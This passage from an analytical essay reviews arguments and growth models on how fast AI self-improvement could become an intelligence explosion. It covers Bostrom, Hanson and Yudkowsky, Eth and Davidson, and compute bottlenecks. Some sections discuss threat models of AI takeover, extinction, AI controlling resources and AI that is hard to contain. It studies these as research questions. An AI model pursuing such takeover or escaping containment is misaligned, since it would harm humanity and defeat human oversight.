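But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling while research productivity fell, because companies increased their research effort fast enough to compensate. When AI systems do the research, each improvement in AI also increases the research effort available for the next one. Harder problems slow the process down only if the difficulty grows faster than the effort. Thorstad doesn't claim to have shown that it does, but concludes that the burden of proof is on proponents of a runaway.

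### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's 2014 book expresses this race as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the optimisation power (skilled design effort) applied to it, divided by its recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence). A runaway requires sustained periods of high optimisation power and low recalcitrance at the same time.

In Bostrom's worked example, outside developers supply constant effort, and the system adds effort of its own in proportion to its intelligence. The example starts at crossover, when the two contributions are equal. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Changing only that assumption has an enormous effect:

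| What happens to recalcitrance as intelligence doubles | Time for intelligence to rise a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| It halves | 18 months |
| It stays the same | 13 years |
| It doubles | over 2,000 years |

In the first case, intelligence becomes infinite just after it reaches a thousand times its starting level. It takes seven and a half months to double and more than fifteen to rise tenfold, then goes from a hundredfold to infinity in the last eight days. Bostrom's fastest case is therefore an intelligence explosion lasting a year and a half, whose end would look like a hard takeoff to anyone who had ignored the first seventeen months.

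Bostrom infers that recalcitrance is falling because computing power had been doubling about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant and that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be strange to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement.

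The first of Thorstad's replies is weaker than it looks. While the effort rose eighteenfold, the number of transistors engineers added to a chip in each two-year cycle rose about three-million-fold. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. This is what Bostrom means by falling recalcitrance, and the fall is almost as steep as he assumed. The effort per doubling did rise eighteenfold, so recalcitrance went up if an improvement means a fixed percentage increase in transistors rather than a fixed number.

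Thorstad's second reply has a similar problem. The chess rating scale is logarithmic. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by roughly ten, so steady progress in rating points is exponential progress in odds. Chalmers had already conceded that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled so that the argument fails. The measure that matters for takeoff is how much AI research a system can do, and a company with twice the computing power can at least run twice as many copies of its AI researcher, even if no copy is any cleverer.

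People disagree about how much copies of an AI researcher would add to research. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson's reply to Thorstad, *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), uses a model that assumes by default that AI research effort grows in proportion to computing power. A commenter objected that human colleagues bring different training and ideas, while copies bring the same ones. Kirk-Giannini replied that a laboratory has to accept weaker candidates as it hires more people, but its thousandth copy of a talented hypothetical researcher, Ava, would be as good as the first and could retrain in something new. The commenter accepted that a couple of copies would raise output in proportion, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" that shared her blind spots.

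The commenter is probably right that returns fall off with large numbers of researchers, since even people with varied ideas duplicate each other's work. This lowers the effective research effort but doesn't necessarily stop a runaway. In Forethought's model, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their useful output by only about 1.7, and every advance makes the next one harder. If the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year once AI matches human research effort, the model still gives more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress within a decade. Technology in general would then advance at about thirty times its old pace, which is very fast but not a hard takeoff.

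### What earlier minds can tell us

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) frames the same question in terms of investment. A machine can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or to get faster or larger hardware, and any of these lets it do more thinking. He calls the gain from this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The process sustains itself if the return is high enough, but if the return is low, the machine improves for a while and then stops.

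Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns might be high comes from human evolution. Brains grew several times larger between our ape-like ancestors and modern people, even though large brains need a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous. Natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains despite these drawbacks if extra thinking had quickly become useless. The enormous gap in ability between people and chimpanzees also opened without any drastic redesign of the brain. Yudkowsky also considered chess programs and the history of computer chips, and admitted that most of this evidence was open to several interpretations. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believed in, so that the evidence could rule some of them out.

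Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the comparison with chimpanzees in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution wasn't selecting animals for their ability to build technology, so a small change that happened to help with technology could have a huge, sudden effect. AI companies, by contrast, look for useful abilities directly. If a small change would turn a nearly useless system into a powerful one, a company has probably found it already.

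Christiano concluded more generally that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but it would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had, and much closer to an intelligence explosion than to a soft takeoff lasting decades.

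Yudkowsky has compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which suggests how a slightly better system could make a sudden difference. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads to 0.9 further improvements on average. One improvement by human engineers then leads to ten in total, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. At 0.99, it leads to a hundred. At 1.01, the total grows without limit, so a small, continuous change in the AI is enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

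The same numbers give some support to Christiano. An AI company whose systems had reached 0.9, let alone 0.99, would already be getting very large returns on its engineers' work, so at least the company would see that it was approaching the threshold. How much warning this gives depends on how long the systems take to get from 0.9 to 1. Continuity makes a hard takeoff less likely to surprise people, but it doesn't limit the speed of progress after the threshold.

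### One project or a whole economy

In 2008, Hanson objected to the idea that a single project could get far ahead of all the others. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the exchange, he asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it plans to improve them in private until it can "take over the world". Hanson asks what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

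The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. It seemed a perfect opportunity for a small group to get far ahead of the rest of the world, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

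Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how quickly a project's output feeds into its next round of work and how much each success helps with the next. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the system that does the designing.

Hanson's claim that progress comes from many small insights now seems right about AI research, but it is a weaker argument against a fast takeoff than it was in 2008. A company with a million copies of a competent AI researcher could look for thousands of small insights at once. His claim works better against the idea that a lone programmer could start a takeoff with one brilliant idea. He also listed reasons why competitors stay close together, including leaked information, shared standards and firms' dependence on each other's products. These affect who wins a takeoff more than how fast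 it happens, since ten companies could go through a fast takeoff together.

Hanson looked for precedents in the economy as a whole. Tools that improve each other often set off a burst of progress, but the burst usually ends quickly. He counted at most three such bursts in human history that substantially and lastingly changed the world's growth rate, and has associated them with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard and would have included the first animal brains.

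Hanson's comparison of AI with the arrival of farming and industry is only partly reassuring. Each of those accelerations was very large, and he has suggested that another of similar size could make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of about fifteen years. But the earlier ones took generations or longer to spread, and many people shared in them. Counting them as two events in roughly 10,000 years gives a rate of about 2% per century. That figure is only a starting point, because it ignores everything we know about AI.

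### Bottlenecks

A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. Thorstad illustrates this with a standard calculation: if an algorithm spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that engineers can speed up and one-tenth on steps they can't, they can never make the whole algorithm more than ten times as fast.

Slow research steps severely constrain a hard takeoff. To fit five years of AI progress into two weeks, research would have to go about 130 times as fast as before, so less than 1% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, could stay at its old speed. Doubling the pace would allow up to half the work to stay at its old speed. Researchers may be able to replace a slow step with something else, but they would have to do this for nearly every slow step at once.

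Some of those steps involve factories, power stations and mines, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make them all thousands of times more efficient overnight. *Making AI Inevitable* cites research suggesting that the problem extends across the economy, because an industry that innovates slowly holds back every industry that depends on it. A software intelligence explosion would avoid most of these constraints but would still need experiments.

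Hendrik Luuk, in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), simulated how much intelligence helps when every idea needs a test. The simulated researcher chooses the most promising idea with a fixed probability, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. Its intelligence does not affect how long each test takes. A researcher that always chose the most promising idea needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

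Luuk also found that a perfect researcher could be at most ten times as fast as one that chose well a tenth of the time. This limit reveals little about real minds, because it follows from defining intelligence as a probability, which can't exceed one. If people choose well only one time in a thousand, a perfect researcher could be up to a thousand times as fast as they are. A more intelligent researcher might also invent a quicker test. Luuk's argument that research speed depends on testing time is more convincing, though Luuk accepts that testing time matters less when the work is purely digital.

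Although AI research is almost entirely digital and many of its experiments are short, training a leading model from scratch takes weeks or months. If each round of self-improvement requires training such a model, a takeoff within weeks has time for one round at most. A hard takeoff therefore needs either very large gains from a single round or a way to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch.

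### How much is left of the runaway

Thorstad asks for "extraordinary evidence" because he considers the runaway an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before anyone looks at the details. The claim he rejects requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He has a strong case that Chalmers and Bostrom didn't establish this. Several of Bostrom's routes to it, such as giving an AI the whole Library of Congress to read, explain how a machine would improve but not why the improvement would continue.

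Some critics answer that acceleration isn't extraordinary, because the world economy has grown faster and faster over thousands of years. Thorstad thinks history shows a few switches from slower to faster steady growth rather than growth that keeps accelerating. Hanson's three accelerations fit that description, so they make another switch less surprising but don't make runaway growth likely.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. This seems right. An AI that became a little better than the best human hackers over a few months would be a serious problem for whoever had to contain it, even if its progress then stopped. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement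 could credibly produce changes that matter for safety in a short time. So Thorstad's objections lower the probability of a hard takeoff more than the probability of a few years' progress in a few months, and they hardly affect the probability that the pace of progress doubles.

### Sudden jumps in past technology

Hanson chose his precedents by hand. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, searched more systematically and published its results in 2020 as *Discontinuous progress in history*. The researchers collected data on nearly forty technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of travel across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. They calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate each new record represented, and counted a jump as large if it represented more than a century.

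They found ten events that clearly passed this test, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. The first atomic bombs also passed, because they released far more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive. About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump.

About a third of the trends that Grace and her colleagues studied had a large jump, but they had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among ordinary technologies is presumably lower. Many of the trends also covered very long periods. The average trend had about one large jump per thousand years, which implies a chance of around 1% in any given decade. The same data therefore suggest a starting probability for a large jump in AI of about 33% over the technology's whole history, or about 1% over the next ten years.

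A jump of this kind also differs from a hard takeoff because it is one step in one measure of performance. None of the ten, including the atomic bomb's sudden advance in explosives, came from a technology improving itself. The results are good evidence that large jumps happen and are uncommon, but much weaker evidence about a feedback loop, which could greatly improve AI through many small steps.

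### Starting probabilities for the outcome

Zach Freitas-Groff took the step from precedent to probability in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He was interested in what superhuman AI might do to people, whatever the speed of the takeoff, and he estimated how often something like extinction followed in several reference classes. These are his weighted averages over fifty years:

| Reference class | Frequency of the worst outcome |
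|---|---|
| Species that met a newly intelligent species and died out | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions that caused human extinction | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems causing human extinction | 0.07% |
| Other proposed threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, causing human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. Choices within a class also matter. The estimates for species range from zero to 67%, depending partly on whether they cover all mammals or only the large ones that disappeared soon after people arrived. Combining those estimates with a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average reduces the result from 6.7% to 0.5%.

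No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the 3.9% can't be an observed frequency. Freitas-Groff uses a standard assumption about unknown probabilities, which gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1) after n threatening inventions that didn't cause extinction. Seven such inventions give about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%, which is close to the range he reports. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many past inventions are counted as threatening.

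Overall, he finds that the probability of superhuman AI causing human extinction by 2070 could start anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in six, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. He also estimates that AI would end up controlling between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, because it includes permanent disempowerment, but narrower than AI control of resources, because people could be better off in a world where AI managed many of them.

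Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that it still shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who says 10% is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals, while someone who says one in 10,000 is probably thinking of asteroids. None of his reference classes makes extinction more likely than not, and few make it negligible.

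His formula can also give a rough starting probability for a hard takeoff. None of Hanson's three accelerations happened within weeks, so the chance that the next one will is 0.5/4, or 12.5%. Using eighty major inventions instead, none of which led to a hard takeoff, gives 0.6%. Neither number is very informative, because the first depends mostly on the formula and the second depends on treating AI like any other invention.

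The arguments from principle show that a hard takeoff is a coherent possibility, and the history of technology shows that sudden jumps are uncommon. Neither is enough to determine whether an AI that is 10% better at research will make the next one 5% or 12% better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that the returns to software research may be high enough for runaway improvement, but that the evidence so far is inconclusive.

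## What growth models say about runaway progress

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces technical progress, and several researchers have recently applied it to AI systems that do AI research. In this model, better AI speeds up progress by adding to the research workforce, but each further improvement takes more work to find. Researchers can try to measure both effects, which makes the equation more useful than further debate about whether intelligence can run away.

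### Explosion or fizzle

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) introduces the idea with an imaginary, fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. If this pattern continues, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress fizzles out.

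If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Eth and Davidson call this case a software intelligence explosion.

Ideas get harder to find whether progress speeds up or slows down. The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

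### The equation

The full model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

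growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

With β at 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate unless more researchers join. A company with human researchers therefore has to keep hiring to maintain a steady rate of improvement.

Once AI systems do all the research, improving the software also enlarges the workforce. The usual assumption is that AI labour equals chips times efficiency, or L = C × A. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. They based this on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and on AI models producing about half a million tokens in a run of up to eight hours on AI research tasks.

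Putting C × A in place of L gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The number of chips is fixed, so only the last factor changes. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and the software improves exponentially.

Two different quantities in this literature go by the name r. Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord uses it for the exponent on A after the substitution, 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 at the same point, when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually differ:

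| λ | β | λ/β | 1 + λ − β | Growth rate after each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 15% higher |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 15% higher |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 13% lower |

Software accelerates equally in the top two rows, even though λ/β is 1.33 in one and 2 in the other. A λ/β above 1 is therefore enough to predict acceleration, but not its speed. Most published estimates are of λ/β, and r stands for λ/β in all the estimates below.

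### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28% a year on large problems by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, though they warn readers not to rely on this estimate.

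They put more weight on analyses by the research group Epoch AI, whose central estimate for image recognition is 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Epoch's other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They thought r could be up to twice as high after counting improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new capabilities, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. Because AI researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing rapidly, Eth and Davidson reduced the range to 0.5–2 for a fixed stock of chips.

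With some reluctance, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if AI can already do all AI research, the stock of chips then stays fixed and nobody steps in to prevent the acceleration. That estimate covers acceleration at any speed, although they thought software might well end up doubling every few days.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models (1.07 to 3.21) starts just above the threshold, but the ranges for vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend well below it.

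They criticized their own numbers because papers on language leave out useful work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that contributed much to the "residual connections" in today's language models. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

As a check, they tried a second measure of effort based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded rates, the company's computing budget was growing at about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight makes research effort grow at about 1.15 a year. Efficiency was growing at about 1.1, so r is roughly 0.96. Changing the measure of effort therefore moved language models from well above the threshold to slightly below it.

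### From r to the speed of a takeoff

Chan and colleagues applied Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to the case of full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the current pace, the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

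A tenfold pace is an intelligence explosion, but a hard takeoff needs about 130 times the old pace. The same equation reaches that pace after 18 doublings, less than two months after the tenfold mark, and the pace becomes infinite a few days later. The calculation therefore produces a hard takeoff, but only in its last days, where the equation is least believable. The software would also have to become about 260,000 times as good on the same chips, compared with about 370 times for the tenfold pace.

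The average λ of 1.40 is also strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas the usual version of the model caps λ at 1 because of crowding. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. The table shows how much the results depend on r, assuming that λ is 1, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and no other bottleneck appears.

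| r | Time to a tenfold pace | Efficiency gain needed for it | Efficiency gain needed for a 130-fold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 7.6 years | 2 quadrillion times | over 10^32 times |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 1 million times | 5 trillion times |
| 1.9 | 14 months | 130 times | 29,000 times |
| 3 | 11 months | 32 times | 1,500 times |

An r just above 1 counts as an explosion mathematically, but software would almost certainly run into physical limits before progress sped up tenfold. A hard takeoff requires r to stay well above 1 through a very large improvement in software.

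Nobody knows how much improvement is possible on fixed chips. Eth and Davidson compare AI training with human learning, which takes the brain roughly 10^24 operations from birth to productive adulthood. By early 2025, developers were using close to 10^26 operations to train the largest models. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be at least a hundredfold gain, and the brain is probably not the limit. That is roughly enough for the tenfold pace if r is 1.9, but it is little evidence on whether a 29,000-fold gain is possible.

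Full automation might also bring a sudden jump in pace before any acceleration begins, because millions of AI researchers would join a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson imagine a first doubling that takes one month. That would divide every time in the table by 4.5, and the gain needed for a hard takeoff with an r of 1.9 would fall from 29,000-fold to about 1,200-fold.

The same jump could make progress fast even if it fizzles, with each doubling taking longer than the last. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Eth and Davidson find that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as good in ten months, at a time when AI could already do all AI research. If r is 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

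### Whether research runs out of chips

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could stop or slow a software intelligence explosion. One is diminishing returns, which r already measures. The others are shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. They think automation could overcome all four, but they describe the evidence as mixed and partly indirect.

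A company needs chips for experiments and for training its next model, but the equation L = C × A assumes that all of them run AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms make further algorithms easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. A shortage of human labour, experiments or training capacity weakens the second loop, even if the AI researchers keep improving.

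In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so a laboratory with more researchers can make do with fewer experiments by designing them better. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so adding researchers without adding chips soon achieves very little, like hiring more cooks for a kitchen with one stove.

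If they are substitutes, λ greater than β is enough for an explosion. If they are complements, the research effort from a fixed stock of chips has an upper limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could have started an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

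Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers during this time. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes. On this basis, they estimated σ at 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

But leading models also became much larger, so useful experiments may have grown too. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

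The second estimate relies on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and the two warn that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The estimate of 2.58 has better data behind it but ignores the growing size of models, so although the study identifies the right question, it doesn't come close to settling it.

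Ho and Whitfill also considered a case between these extremes, where σ is exactly 1 and computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26%, and r falls to a third of its original value. Their highest central estimate drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, so all of their central estimates fall below the threshold.

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with mild complementarity (a σ of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Five years of progress would then take two months, which is still an intelligence explosion, but a 130-fold speedup would be out of reach. A chip shortage could therefore rule out a takeoff within weeks while leaving one within months possible.

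### Whether small experiments are enough

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around the shortage. More efficient software would let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, or work on improvements that need little computing, such as better instructions for an existing model.

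In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the best AI models keep growing and useful experiments have to grow with them. Better software makes both cheaper in the same proportion, so the number of experiments a company can afford stays the same. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size would let it run a thousand times as many, but that gain would come only once. For smaller experiments to sustain an explosion, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from them.

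OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This is good evidence that small experiments can be informative, but weaker evidence that researchers can use them to find the next important idea, since the value of some ideas is apparent only in large models. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when models are trained with a lot of computing power, but relatively small gains when they are trained with little.

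One of the most important uncertainties about r is how much past progress depended on scale. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving about 2.6 for everything else. If the same holds from now on, a company that stopped adding chips could also lose most of its software progress. Chan and colleagues accept that growing computing power has probably biased estimates of r upwards, but point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, which biases them downwards.

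Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose randomly assigning researchers large or small computing budgets and measuring how much less those with small budgets discover. They also suggest testing which ideas from small models still work in large ones. These experiments would provide much better evidence than another estimate from paper counts, but few organisations have enough computing power to test an idea at the largest scale, which takes as much as training a leading model.

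Data could also run short. Research that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that after 2028 there won't be enough new internet text to keep AI improving even at today's pace. AI systems can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI research partly shares this advantage, because an AI can try a change and measure whether it helped. In biology it might have to wait for laboratory experiments, so AI could improve very quickly at AI research without improving as quickly at everything else.

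### Capability and efficiency

The standard model treats better software as if it were more researchers. Ord points out that it therefore describes a labour explosion, in which the number of AI workers grows but none of them has to get smarter. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides progress into capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency in this model.

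An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI systems doing research grows, but they can't do the remaining human tasks, so people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimated a separate r for each. For efficiency, he combined four estimates and got about 1.33 doublings a year. Research staff at leading companies doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

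Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of that growth to software. He then estimated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

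The capability figure's apparent margin depends on 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI. If long projects make up more of the work in a real laboratory than in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates less of the remaining work, and the returns are lower. The efficiency figure comes from four estimates that range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and the study periods for efficiency and staff growth don't match.

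Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times to see how often both conditions held:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough: a software intelligence explosion | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

The 49% is not the probability of a hard takeoff. Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates, and they don't represent anyone's considered beliefs, so he says the 49% isn't even the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He also counts any self-sustaining acceleration as an explosion, however slow. Efficiency returns of 1.07 correspond to the top row of the earlier table, where reaching a tenfold pace takes more than seven years and requires an impossible amount of improvement.

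The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and for training, and a shortage of either could prevent an explosion in draws that are counted as explosions. However, it also never reaches full automation, and it treats superhuman judgement about which research to pursue as just another efficiency gain, so an explosion that depended on such judgement could be faster than any in the model.

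Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. A better estimate of the probability should therefore start with measuring how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

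Chan and colleagues know of no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest of the research. They cite a model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation can keep the remaining human tasks from limiting progress, but that model lets AI improve both hardware and software.

### The time for one trip round the loop

Even with plenty of chips and no tasks left for humans, some steps take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and even a thousand extra researchers can't use the new model until training finishes.

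Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also improve the next model, so progress accelerates less. Davidson has estimated that training would make the transition from full automation to superhuman AI one to three times as long. Companies might also improve a model repeatedly without retraining it, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement is possible that way.

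Ord argues that this delay matters much more than the standard equation implies. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every slight gain immediately fed into the next, but real improvement comes in steps. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of improvement the generation time, by analogy with populations and nuclear chain reactions.

He proves that software quality can reach infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The total time for all generations must stay finite, however many there are, and the total gain must grow without limit. If each generation takes a year, a decade has only ten generations, and ten finite gains add up to a finite total.

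Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks fast enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total time is infinite, so growth is still finite at any given date, however large each gain is. But if the times shrink slightly faster, with the nth generation taking time proportional to 1/n^1.01, the total is finite, and even small, diminishing gains can add up to infinity within that time.

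The speed explosion that Chalmers described meets both conditions. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had given the same example in 1985. In it, computer speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, then after three, and so on, so it becomes infinite at year 4.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because it takes that long to build a factory or complete a training run. The first four doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, as before. The fifth finishes at year 4, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which is sixteenfold annual growth. This is very fast, but it is exponential, so there is no longer a singularity. Doublings come eight times as often as at the start, which is well short of a hard takeoff.

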